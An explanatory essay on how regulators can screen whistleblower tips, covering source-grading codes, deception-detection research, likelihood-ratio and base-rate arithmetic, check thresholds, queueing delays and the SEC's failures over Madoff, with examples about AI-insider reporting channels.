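| A | Reliable: no doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competency; a history of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts; mostly valid information in the past | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts; some valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts; some valid information in the past | 4 | Doubtful |
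| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: conflicts with earlier information |
| F | Unknown: too little information to judge | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A code of A5 means that a trusted source has reported something improbable, and E1 means that independent sources have confirmed a report from an unreliable source. Rating the source and the information separately helps readers avoid dismissing a good report because of who sent it. A reader might give an E to either of the two people who send the SEC thousands of tips a year, but would still have to choose a number for each tip.

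The code suits sources that an agency uses repeatedly. Most people who report wrongdoing do so once, so nearly all of them would get an F. If they describe something nobody has reported before, the content gets a 6. An honest insider's first warning about an unreleased AI model would probably be F6, the same code as an anonymous rumour. The letter also combines trustworthiness and competence, so a C could mean a capable person who sometimes lies or an honest one who often misunderstands.

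Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review earlier research in which officers most often assigned matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. Some matching is reasonable, since good sources tend to supply true information. But the research also suggests that officers used the letter as a cue to the number, which defeats the purpose of having two scales. People who read the codes also interpreted them inconsistently. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains compared pairs of graded reports and, in a separate task, assigned a probability to each grade. In about a third of cases, the two sets of answers conflicted or left the order unclear.

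Kelly and colleagues ran experiments with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw only the codes, with no intelligence attached, and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they would be to use it. They gave most of these ratings twice. Better grades on either scale raised the ratings, and the public responded much as the analysts did. Earlier work had suggested that analysts are least consistent when the letter and the number disagree, as in A5. This pattern disappeared when Kelly and colleagues scored the errors differently, so the evidence that mixed grades confuse people is now weak. Some analysts were more consistent than others across different kinds of code. A screening unit could check its readers' consistency by putting old reports back in the queue and comparing each reader's two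 decisions.

### What an interviewer can tell from manner

Investigators often want to meet the person who made a report to see whether they seem honest. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

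In most of these experiments, as Hartwig and Bond explain in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), college students lie or tell the truth about their attitudes or about something they witnessed. The students have little at stake, but accuracy is similar across settings, which suggests that liars with more at stake are not much easier to spot. In a later analysis, which Science News reported in *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found no advantage for experienced judges. The best individual score was about 75%, no higher than the best score that guessing would have produced.

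Levine (2018) points out that people around the world believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. But an employee who is risking a career to talk to a regulator has good reason to be nervous. Across 153 samples, Hartwig and Bond found that people also strongly associated seeming incompetent with lying (a correlation of 0.59). An interviewer may therefore think that someone who gets confused about technical details is lying, when the confusion is a reason to check their competence. The interviewer may also overestimate a fluent speaker's honesty and understanding.

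Interviews are still useful for the answers people give. An interviewer can ask the accountant which records she opened, who else saw them, and what innocent explanation she considered and why she rejected it. Her answers provide facts that someone can check, and the last question directly tests her competence. Because a person's manner is such weak evidence, an agency loses little by asking these questions in writing, which it can do without learning who she is.

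### How far one document should move a screener

A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the report is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the report is false. To update an estimate, the screener expresses it as odds and multiplies:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the report is true, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

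In Bond and DePaulo's figures, judges believed 61% of the people telling the truth and 53% of the liars, so the ratio for an interviewer's impression of honesty is 0.61 / 0.53, or about 1.15. If a screener starts with a 10% estimate, the odds are 1 to 9, and a good impression raises the estimate to about 11%. Even this overstates the impression's value, because it assumes that every false report is a lie. Someone who has sincerely misjudged the facts will seem as honest as someone who is right.

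A document can add more credibility, but how much more depends on how the report could be false. The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose the accountant attaches a shipping record showing that goods left the warehouse twelve days after the sale appeared in the books. Before seeing the record, the screener thought there was a 10% chance that she was right, a 45% chance that she was sincerely mistaken, and a 45% chance that the claim was invented or idle rumour.

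| Possibility | Estimate before | Chance that such a record comes with the report | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is true | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| Sincere misjudgment | 45% | 70% | 72% |
| Invention or rumour | 45% | 10% | 10% |

Across both kinds of false report, 40% would come with such a record, so the likelihood ratio is 80 / 40, or 2. The record nearly rules out invention, but most of that probability moves to sincere misjudgment, because an accountant who didn't know about the storage contract would have found the same record. A screener who worried only about liars would have used a ratio of 80 / 10, or 8, and put the probability that the report is true at 47%.

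The sales contract would be much better evidence if it states that the customer becomes the owner only on delivery, because that would largely rule out the innocent explanation. If, among reports that already include the shipping record, such a contract is ten times as likely to accompany a true report as a false one, it would raise the estimate from 18% to 69%. Before giving credit for an attachment, a screener should therefore ask how an honest but mistaken person might have obtained it.

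### Cues that screeners commonly use

Screeners also judge a report by features they can recognise at a glance. For most of these features, the support below comes from judges' reasoning and likelihood-ratio arithmetic rather than from counts of tips that proved true, so the direction of each feature's effect on credibility is more certain than its size.

Specific detail counts in a report's favour if outsiders could not easily know it and the agency can check it. The courts' reasoning in *Draper*, *Gates* and *J.L.* strongly supports this. Unchecked detail counts for much less, because a liar can invent names and dates, and a language model can produce pages of them in seconds. Detail also does little to show that the person reporting is competent, because people can describe an event minutely and still misunderstand it.

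Documents also make a report more credible, within the limits of the accountant's example. How much their absence should count against a report depends on how easily an honest reporter could have obtained them. If 80% of true reports and 40% of false ones include a document, the odds that a report is true fall to a third of what they were when it lacks one. If employers make copying so difficult that only 20% of true reports and 10% of false ones include a document, having one still doubles the odds, but lacking one reduces them by only about a tenth. Reports from employees of secretive companies should therefore lose very little credibility for lacking documents.

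Insider status is evidence of access to relevant information if the person worked close to the matter. An engineer who builds an AI company's website is an insider, but may know no more than a customer about how the company tests its models. Insiders make up a large share of the SEC's award winners, but without knowing their share of all tips, this is only weak support for preferring them.

Anonymity counts against a report mainly because the agency cannot look up the person's job or record, and nobody can hold them responsible for a lie. In *Gates*, the majority gave more weight to a report from an honest citizen when fabricating it would be a crime. But truthful people also have a strong reason to hide their names if they fear retaliation, so anonymity alone should lower a report's credibility only slightly. The majority also rejected any standard that left almost no room for anonymous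 tips, observing that they often help solve crimes.

A grievance against the employer is probably weaker evidence against a report than it seems. It gives a person a motive to lie or exaggerate, and anger can lead someone to mistake ordinary conduct for fraud. But the grievance can also result from the wrongdoing itself, if the company punished an employee for objecting. A complaint that the employee first made internally, before any dispute, is less likely to stem from the dispute than one that first appeared after a dismissal. Under *Gates*, a detailed first-hand account can outweigh doubts about motive.

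The prospect of a financial reward discourages some bad reports and encourages others. Because the SEC and the IRS pay only when a case succeeds, a knowingly false report is unlikely to earn anything. But a weak claim takes little effort to send and might earn millions, which encourages the kind of speculation the IRS complains about. The narcotics bureau paid Hereford, the informant in *Draper*, small sums over about six months, and the officer who handled him had always found his information accurate. His record made him credible, and the payments gave him a reason to protect it. A person who files one claim for a large award has no such record to protect. Without knowing more, a screener should treat the hope of an award as roughly neutral.

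### When several reports agree

Agreement between reports can be very strong evidence, but only if the reports are independent. Suppose five employees separately report that their company books sales early, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, the screener can multiply the ratios to get 3⁵, or 243, which raises an initial 10% estimate that the claim is true to 96%. If all five employees are repeating what one colleague told them, their reports count as one, and the estimate rises only to 25%.

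Screeners can look for signs that several reports share an origin, such as identical phrases, the same attachment, or a burst of reports just after a news article. A shared mistake is especially strong evidence, because two people can independently give the correct date of a meeting but are unlikely to choose the same wrong date by chance. Reports with a shared origin may still be true, since colleagues may discuss a real problem before reporting it, but the screener should count them as fewer independent reports than the number received.

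Reports that supply different parts of a story are less likely to be copies of each other. In *Rugendorf v. United States* (1964), which the majority in *Gates* discussed, one informant said he had seen stolen furs in a man's home. Another named the thief, and a third said the man sold stolen goods for that thief. Police reports also placed the two men together. If the informants had all heard the whole story as a rumour, at least one would probably have repeated more than one part of it.

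Witnesses who each saw something for themselves can also misinterpret it in the same way. Five warehouse workers might each notice, on different days, that goods already sold were still on the shelves. They are very unlikely to have all made this up, but if none of them had seen the storage contract, all five could wrongly suspect fraud. Similarly, five engineers might separately watch an AI model pass a dangerous test without knowing that the scoring program has a fault. An engineer who had checked the scoring program could settle the question, but a sixth report of the same result would add almost nothing.

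## Setting the threshold when true reports are rare

A likelihood ratio is applied to a starting estimate, which the accountant examples assumed was 10%. For a report picked at random, the starting estimate should be the base rate, the share of all incoming reports that are true and serious. On a channel open to the public, the base rate may be far below 10%. Agencies rarely know their base rates, so the figures in the next example are hypothetical.

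### Fifteen true reports among 15,000

Suppose an agency receives 15,000 reports a year, of which 15 are true and serious. Its first readers pass on 90% of the true reports and only 5% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 18.

| Stage | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 15 | 14,985 | 0.1% |
| After a first reading | 13.5 | 749 | 1.8% |
| After a second, independent reading | 12 | 37 | 24% |

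After one reading, investigators would have 763 reports and would have to open about 56 of them for each true one. This happens even when the readers do reasonably well, because there are so many false reports that 5% of them far outnumber 90% of the 15 true ones.

Software that watches networks for intruders has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson showed that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a detector's performance. Likewise, if the first readers in the example caught every true report instead of 90%, the share of true reports among those passed on would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. If they instead halved the share of false reports they let through, it would rise to 3.5%.

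A second reading takes little work, since it covers 763 reports rather than 15,000, and it leaves about 12 true reports among 50. It also raises the number of true reports missed each year from 1.5 to nearly 3. An agency more worried about misses could have both readers read every report and let either one pass it on to investigators. It would then miss 0.15 true reports a year, but investigators would receive about 1,476 reports, 1% of them true.

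### When both readers share a blind spot

The second reading works this well only if the two readers make unrelated mistakes. Suppose half of the 749 false reports got through because of an error that neither reader can detect. Perhaps both are lawyers, and the error lies in how an engineer scored a test. The second reader passes all of those reports and 5% of the rest. Investigators then receive about 12 true reports among 405, or 3%, so the second reading helps very little. A second reader from another profession would probably catch more of these errors than a better lawyer would.

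Readers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's decisions. The FBI received two tips about Nikolas Cruz before he shot and killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. *Statement of David Bowdich* (Bowdich, 2018), which the FBI's deputy director gave to a Senate committee, describes how the bureau handled them. The first tip was about a YouTube comment, posted under Cruz's name, about becoming "a professional school shooter". An agent interviewed the tipster, searched some databases, concluded that he could not identify the poster, and closed the lead.

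Three months later, a close friend of the Cruz family called the FBI and said that Cruz had bought weapons, had threatened his mother with a rifle, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The operator searched the FBI's records and found the closed lead. She consulted her supervisor, and the tip was closed without being passed to any field office. Bowdich did not explain why. The earlier lead should have worried them rather than reassured them, because a second person, apparently unconnected with the first, had now supplied the identity that the agent had lacked.

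The FBI line handled far more tips than any securities regulator does. In 2017 it received about 765,000 calls and 735,000 email tips, with just over 160 staff. If each worked 1,800 hours a year, they had between eleven and twelve minutes per tip. The FBI later doubled the number of supervising agents who review what the operators take down. This adds a second reading, but how independent it is depends on what the supervisors see first.

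### A small channel for specialists

Suppose that a channel serves only people who work on advanced AI models. It receives 200 reports a year, of which 4 are true and serious, and its readers are as accurate as before. They pass on 3.6 true reports and 9.8 false ones, so investigators receive about 13, of which 27% are true. That share is slightly higher after one reading than it was after two on the large channel. The base rate is twenty times higher, 2% instead of 0.1%, which raises the odds that a report is true slightly more than an extra reading with a likelihood ratio of 18 would.

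One person reading full time could spend nine hours on each of the 200 reports, whereas the SEC's early-stage staff had perhaps 13 minutes per tip.

Real specialist channels are often about this size. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received 261 allegations about reactors, nuclear materials and their suppliers in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. The SEC received roughly 26,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2026, about a hundred times as many, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. An allegation to the NRC typically contains one to three concerns. Over five years, the NRC substantiated about 22% of the concerns about reactors and 47% of those about materials. Those rates are far above the 2% in the example, but they include minor matters. They also include potential wrongdoing that companies reported about themselves,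 which made up nearly half of all wrongdoing concerns in 2024.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority closed 395 whistleblowing reports between April and June 2026 and took significant action in 14% of them, as Akin's *UK Whistleblowing Update* (2026) records. A smaller channel can have a lower rate of action. England's Regulator of Social Housing handled 40 disclosures in the year to March 2024 and investigated 17, but none led to regulatory action, according to Inside Housing's *Regulator of Social Housing reports 66% rise in whistleblowing allegations*. The reports may still have been true, since in 12 of the 17 cases the landlord assured the regulator that it knew of the problem and was dealing with it.

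Some small channels receive too few tips, the opposite of the SEC's problem. India's securities regulator offers rewards of up to 100 million rupees for information on insider trading. *Whistleblower tipoffs on insider trading up sharply as Sebi gets 25* (Mampatta, 2026) reports that the regulator received five tip-offs in the scheme's first six years and 25 in the following year.

The small-channel example is weakest in assuming that readers would be as accurate as they are on a public channel. Much of what they reject on a public channel is noise, while false reports from engineers who test AI models will mostly be sincere misjudgments, which are harder to spot. If readers passed 40% of these false reports instead of 5%, investigators would receive 82 reports, of which 4% were true. An agency could still look at 82 reports in a year, but it would struggle with the cost and skill needed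 to check each one, and extra readers of the same kind would not help with that.

### How an AI channel could acquire the SEC's problem

AI insiders would not necessarily send a regulator as many tips as the SEC receives, because so few people have watched an unreleased model being tested. If there were 10,000 such people and one in fifty sent a report each year, the regulator would receive 200 reports a year. But people outside this group may also use a channel meant for it.

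The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on providers of general-purpose models, runs separate reporting tools for different senders. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous tool for people professionally connected to a provider and a complaints tool for everyone else, which requires them to identify themselves. The separation is useful, but it is hard to confirm that an anonymous sender has such a connection. In New York, Attorney General Letitia James has publicly invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to use her office's portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* warns companies to expect concerns there "whether well-founded or not".

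If the specialist channel also received 14,800 reports from the public, none of them true, the same readers would still pass on 3.6 true reports, but out of a total of 753, or about one in 210. A separate queue for people who can show some knowledge of a developer's internal work would restore most of the earlier odds.

Writing a complaint used to take time and some expertise, which discouraged people with little to say. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* describes British public bodies struggling with more complaints now that chatbots have removed that filter. Complaints have also become longer. The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk* reports that South Africa's financial ombud, which used to decide whether to investigate from a paragraph or two, now receives 150-page documents that often cite invented court cases.

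A rule against AI-written reports would be a mistake, even if staff could detect them. The National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* notes that a complaint drafted with AI may still have merit. In *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026), whistleblower lawyers said that AI was producing a surge of tips, some of which might eventually become compelling cases. An engineer who writes English badly, or who fears that a manager would recognise her style, has a good reason to use a chatbot.

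Publicity can change both the number of reports and the share that are true. A panel blew off a Boeing 737 Max in flight in January 2024. By the end of May, the US Federal Aviation Administration had received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). Publicity can raise the base rate of true reports if it persuades employees with real knowledge to speak, or lower it if it mainly prompts people who have read the news. Even if the base rate rises, the reports arrive within weeks of each other, when the agency is also busy with the accident.

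### When a check is worth its cost

How sure should a screener be before sending a report for checking? Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *L* the loss that a check would avert if it is true, and *C* the cost of the check. If the agency checks, it pays *C* for certain and averts *L* with probability *p*. So a check is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

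The second form gives the threshold. Suppose a brief check costs $2,000 and would avert a loss of $1 million if the report is true. The check is then worthwhile for any report with more than a 0.2% chance of being true. In the large channel, unread reports fall below that threshold (0.1%), and reports that pass one reading exceed it (1.8%). A full investigation costing $100,000 is worthwhile only above 10%, which reports reach only after the second reading. Screening is done in stages because each stage costs more than the last, and the cheaper stages raise the probability enough to justify the next one.

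*C* should include staff time and the harm an inquiry does to an innocent firm or person. *L* is the loss that a check would avert, which can be much smaller than the harm described. If a developer has already released a model for anyone to download, confirming that it is dangerous may prevent little harm. When staff cannot make every worthwhile check, they should start with those that have the highest ratio of *p* × *L* to *C*. A check with a 2% chance of averting a $1 million loss for $1,000 should come before one with a 20% chance of averting the same loss for $50,000.

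A regulator can also wait before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly when intruders are rare and that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it analyses policies based on waiting times. For a regulator, this would mean holding a weak report open for a while in case another arrives, though harm could occur in the meantime.

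### Reports that allege a catastrophe

The rule works badly when the claimed harm is very large. Suppose someone writes that an AI model will help terrorists kill a million people. If an agency values each life at $10 million, *L* is $10 trillion, and a check that costs $2,000 is worth making if the chance that the writer is right exceeds one in five billion. No screener can tell a probability of one in five billion from one in a million, so the agency would have to check every such claim, however implausible. People would soon learn that they could get attention by predicting mass death.

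A screener can lower *p* for an extravagant claim, since it is as easy to write as a modest one. But *p* may not fall as fast as the alleged *L* rises.

One option is to accept the consequence and make the first check very short, perhaps ten minutes to see whether the model exists and ask the sender what they saw. For 200 reports a year, that takes 33 hours. For 15,000, it takes 2,500 hours, or about 1.4 full-time staff, which is manageable for a large agency but not trivial. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service is moving this way for ordinary complaints. LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman* reported that the service expects 15% more complaints than it budgeted for, partly because of AI, and is introducing a registration stage to confirm that a complaint is within scope and ready to investigate before a caseworker gets it.

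The FBI comes close to checking every terrorism report. Its policy requires staff to review, document and assess each threat or suspicious incident, according to the *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2020) by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG). In a report on FBI assessments of all kinds, GAO (2026) counted about 127,000 that the bureau opened and closed from 2018 through 2024. An assessment needs an authorised purpose but no particular factual basis, and agents must use the least intrusive method available. About 14% of those classed as Type I/II became investigations, a respectable share given how little is required to open an assessment. Checking every report risks making each check less thorough. In 2015 the FBI ordered field offices to run specific database searches and interview the subjects of counterterrorism assessments,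 but its own later reviews found that some offices had not complied.

An agency can also cap the number of detailed checks for each category of claim, say at twenty a quarter for alleged catastrophes, and choose which reports to check by the quality of their evidence. Exaggeration can then get a report into the catastrophe category but can't raise its rank there, because every report in the category alleges a catastrophe. The drawback is that a true report may rank below the top twenty and go unchecked. A fixed cap works worst just after a public incident, when insiders may be most willing to write.

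The most useful reply, I would have the agency adopt for every report, is to take severity from the evidence instead of the allegation.

The screener asks what the enclosed material would establish if it is authentic. Suppose an engineer encloses a log of a model breaking into a test network and adds that civilisation will end within a year. The log supports only the claim about the break-in, so the screener estimates the loss that such an ability could cause and ignores the prediction. A report with no evidence gets a modest default estimate for its category. If only documents counted as evidence, this rule would penalise employees who cannot safely copy them, so a first-hand account that names the test, the date and the place where the log is kept should count too.

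### Evidence from child-protection hotlines

Child-protection agencies in the United States face these trade-offs when they decide how to respond to about four million calls a year. They often decide within minutes, and they cannot visit every family. *Sibyl (2021)*, a study of tools for call screeners, cites figures showing that agencies investigated 56% of referrals and found abuse or neglect in only 16.8% of those. That is about five investigations that confirm nothing for each one that does. Under the rule, this can be reasonable because a missed case can end in a child's death. The weakest reports that agencies investigate must be even less likely to be confirmed, since 16.8% is an average.

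Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Ranking reports better can reduce misses without adding investigations. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 4,681 observations. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could also consult a score from 1 to 20. A statistical model calculated the score from past child-welfare records to predict whether the child would enter foster care within two years.

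The teams investigated about 30% of referrals, and access to the score did not change the overall rate. Yet children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Investigations of children with high scores did not increase. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered both the score and how much difference a visit would make, which *L* is meant to represent.

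The trial took place in one county, on a hotline where true reports are much more common than in the 15,000-report example, so the 21% figure doesn't predict what a regulator would achieve. But the trial shows that a unit with a fixed number of investigations can prevent more harm by changing which reports it investigates. Grimon and Mills could measure this because hospital records showed what happened to children whether or not anyone had investigated. A financial or AI regulator seldom has comparable data.

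### Why queues lengthen suddenly

The threshold also determines how long reports wait. Suppose reports arrive at random and one specialist checks them, taking a day on average but with wide variation. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, if the specialist is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, a new report waits an average of *u* / (1 − *u*) days before the specialist starts on it.

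| Share of time the specialist is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day |
| 80% | 4 days |
| 90% | 9 days |
| 95% | 19 days |
| 99% | 99 days |

The wait climbs so steeply because unused time can't be saved for later. If the specialist runs out of reports one week, those idle hours don't help when six arrive together the next. A unit with plenty of slack clears such a backlog within days, but one that is nearly always busy is still working through it when the next cluster arrives. If every check took exactly one day, the waits would be half as long but would climb just as sharply.

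A manager who sees a unit coping while busy 90% of the time may think it can absorb 10% more work. The extra work would keep it busy 99% of the time and make the average wait eleven times as long. Haines's *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* reports that the public services ombudsman for Wales told a parliamentary committee that her office had "reached capacity" after complaints rose by 10% to a record 3,500, and that staff were having to queue new cases. Longer reports also add to the load. If chatbots double the time each report takes to review, a unit that was busy 45% of the time becomes busy 90% of the time, and the average wait grows about twenty-two-fold.

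A priority lane shortens the wait for urgent reports but lengthens it for the others. Suppose the specialist is busy 90% of the time and a third of the work goes into an urgent lane that always comes first. Urgent reports wait 1.3 days on average and the rest about 13, while the average over all reports stays at 9. If screeners grow more cautious and mark two-thirds of the work urgent, those reports wait 2.3 days and the rest 22.5. Once the total work exceeds what the specialist can do, urgent reports may still move quickly, but the backlog of other reports grows without limit and the specialist never checks some of them.

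If a screener mistakenly puts a true report in the slow lane, it may lose its value as logs expire and witnesses change jobs. An agency can limit this loss by raising a report's priority after a fixed time, or by reserving every tenth check for the oldest report in the slow lane. Either measure makes urgent reports wait slightly longer.

### Estimating misses by re-reading closed reports

An agency can look for true reports it wrongly closed by having someone re-examine a random sample of closed reports, ideally without seeing the first reader's decision. If staff re-examine 400 of 14,237 closed reports and find 2 that prove true, the estimate is 2 × 14,237 / 400, or about 71 true reports among all those closed. With only 2 found, the uncertainty is large, and the real number could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 260.

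When true reports are very rare, a random sample of closed reports may contain none of them. In the large-channel example, the first reading closed 14,237 reports, including 1.5 true ones. A sample of 500 would have about a 5% chance of containing one. If the auditors found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 85 of the closed reports were true. That bound is too loose to be useful, because the whole year's intake contained only 15 true reports. They would do better to sample heavily from reports that the first reader found hard to close and lightly from the rest, and then weight the results accordingly. In the small-channel example, staff could re-read all 187 closed reports.

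Auditors can also count reports that staff handled inadequately, which are more common than proven misses. After several attacks by people it had previously looked into, the FBI in 2017 reviewed counterterrorism assessments it had closed between 2014 and 2016. It judged 6% of them inadequate. DOJ OIG then found that the FBI had left nearly 40% of those inadequate assessments unaddressed for 18 months. When the FBI re-examined them, some led to new investigations. DOJ OIG also doubted that the review had shown the full extent of the weaknesses, because field offices had carried it out inconsistently.

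Re-examining closed reports burdens the people named in them. FBI lawyers advised field offices that running new database checks on everyone whose assessment had been closed could affect the civil liberties of people agents had already properly assessed. Some offices ran the checks anyway and reopened assessments based on new information. Rereading what the agency already holds raises fewer objections than collecting more, but it will also reveal less.

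Later events can reveal true reports that were wrongly closed and that re-reading the files would not catch. Using California data for 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculated that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier, uninvestigated report. Not all of those reports were wrongly closed, since the maltreatment may have begun later. Similarly, whenever a regulator learns of a scandal through the press or a court, it could search its closed reports for the company's name.

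A screening unit can also test its readers by adding old reports that proved true to the queue, with names and dates changed. If readers pass on 45 out of 50, the agency can estimate that they catch about 90% of such reports, give or take 8 percentage points, no matter how rare true reports are among incoming tips. The test works only for kinds of wrongdoing that the agency has already confirmed, and a new channel for AI reports would have no confirmed reports to use.

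## Technical claims that screeners could not judge

A screener can recognise every old report planted in the queue and still dismiss a true one because they can't follow its argument. Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist in Boston, told Congress that he wrote to the SEC about Bernard Madoff in 2000, 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008 (House Committee on Financial Services, *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures*, 2009). Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The scheme ended only when he could no longer meet withdrawals and confessed in December 2008.

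The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (OIG-509) counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, or arguably eight if the three versions of Markopolos's complaint are counted separately. The others included a hedge fund manager's letter, an anonymous note from someone who had withdrawn over $5 million, and a set of emails that SEC examiners found while inspecting another firm. Inspector General Kotz (2009) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that a competent examination after any of these complaints could have exposed the fraud.

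### Counting the options

Madoff said he used a strategy called a "split-strike conversion", in which he would buy shares in 30 to 35 large companies, chosen to track the S&P 100 index, and trade two kinds of option on the index. He would sell call options, which brought in income but gave up any gains above a set level. He would use put options, which he had to buy, to limit losses below a set level. According to a marketing document from a fund that invested with Madoff, the calls and the puts each covered the same dollar value as the shares.

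Markopolos checked whether enough options existed. His calculation is in the submission he sent again in March 2001, which the agency later released as the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001). Each contract covered $100 times the level of the index. On 2 May 2000 the index closed at 776.75, so one contract covered $77,675 of shares. On the Chicago exchange, all investors together held 102,745 call contracts:

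102,745 × $77,675 ≈ $8.0 billion

Markopolos estimated that Madoff's strategy held between $3 billion and $7 billion. Madoff would have needed 38% of all the index call options in existence at $3 billion, and 88% at $7 billion. Other traders would have noticed a customer of that size and moved their prices against him. By March 2001, journalists preparing an article about Madoff believed that investors had committed over $12 billion to the fund. At the index level of May 2000, that amount would have required one and a half times as many calls as existed.

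The calculation is simple multiplication, but a reader has to know what an option contract covers and why the exchange's total sets a limit. The argument also has a gap, because Madoff could have bought options privately from banks. An employee of the other firm had already considered that possibility in the emails that SEC examiners found in April 2004, and thought it inconceivable that anyone would have taken the other side of so many trades.

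Some of Markopolos's other arguments were weaker. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), he told Congress that the strategy as described could not have beaten Treasury bills after fees. *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) simulated a similar strategy on market data from 1990 to 2008. The simulation returned 11.7% a year, compared with the 10.6% that Madoff's largest feeder fund reported, though more realistic option prices lowered the simulated return by about five percentage points. The average return was therefore less implausible than Markopolos thought, but the steadiness of the returns was not believable. The reported returns had a standard deviation of 2.45% a year, compared with 10.7% in the simulation.

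Markopolos had made that point too, noting that Madoff reported 3 losing months out of 87 while the market had 26. A screener who found the mistake about average returns might have distrusted everything else, although the option count didn't depend on that mistake.

### Routing by address

In May 2000 Ed Manion, an SEC employee in Boston with long experience as a trader and fund manager, arranged for Markopolos to meet Grant Ward, a senior enforcement official there. Markopolos testified that he and Manion both thought Ward had understood nothing he was told. Ward didn't pursue the matter. In 2001 Boston sent Markopolos's second submission to the New York office, which decided one day after receiving it not to investigate, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General.

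The third attempt began better. In October 2005 Markopolos spent several hours with Mike Garrity, a branch chief in Boston. Garrity found some of the mathematics difficult, so Markopolos drew the strategy on a whiteboard, repeating the harder parts until Garrity understood. An ordinary manager could evidently learn enough to judge the claim, but he needed hours of explanation from the person making it, and the first person to read a tip has only minutes to assess it.

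But Madoff's firm was in New York, and a witness whose testimony the SEC released said he sent complaints mainly to the regional office where the firm was located. Boston therefore referred the case to New York. Markopolos recalled Garrity telling him that if Madoff had been in New England, inspectors would have been in his office the next day. The referral took the report away from the one manager who had learned to understand it. In New York, branch chief Meaghan Cheung received a 21-page document and an offer to answer questions by telephone.

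### The outside check

Someone running a Ponzi scheme who only pretends to trade can produce any number of convincing statements, so the obvious check is to ask a third party whether the trades took place. SEC staff could have asked several organisations, including the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of shareholdings, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which then supervised brokers and could supply trading data. Kotz's testimony describes five occasions on which SEC staff started such a check or came close to starting one.

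| Occasion | Who could have confirmed the trades | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | DTC | Got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| First examination, 2004–05 | NASD | Drafted a request for data but never sent it, because reviewing the reply would take too long |
| Second examination, 2004–05 | A financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account showed no activity in the period, and did not follow up |
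| Investigation, 2005–06 | NASD | Learned that he held no options on the date they asked about, and did not follow up |
| Investigation, 2005–06 | Madoff's supposed trading partners in Europe | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

The NASD's reply in the last investigation was not conclusive, because Madoff claimed to trade options in Europe, where the NASD might not have seen them. The obvious next step was to ask his European trading partners. If a letter to them costs $5,000 in staff time and could avert a loss of even $1 billion, the threshold rule from the previous section justifies sending it whenever the chance of fraud exceeds one in 200,000.

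### A familiar offence in place of the alleged one

The 2004 and 2005 examinations both concentrated on front-running, in which a broker uses knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them, an offence that broker inspectors know well. The investigation that followed Markopolos's 2005 complaint was mostly about whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that gave him money had told their investors enough. Staff could work on all of these questions without finding out whether Madoff traded at all.

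Markopolos had made this easier for them. He offered front-running as an alternative explanation in 2000, and still allowed a slight chance of it in 2005. He also had a financial reason to mention it. The SEC's reward scheme covered only insider-trading cases, and he noted in the email accompanying his 2005 complaint that he had added wording in case front-running qualified. Limiting rewards to one offence encourages people to describe other offences as if they were that one.

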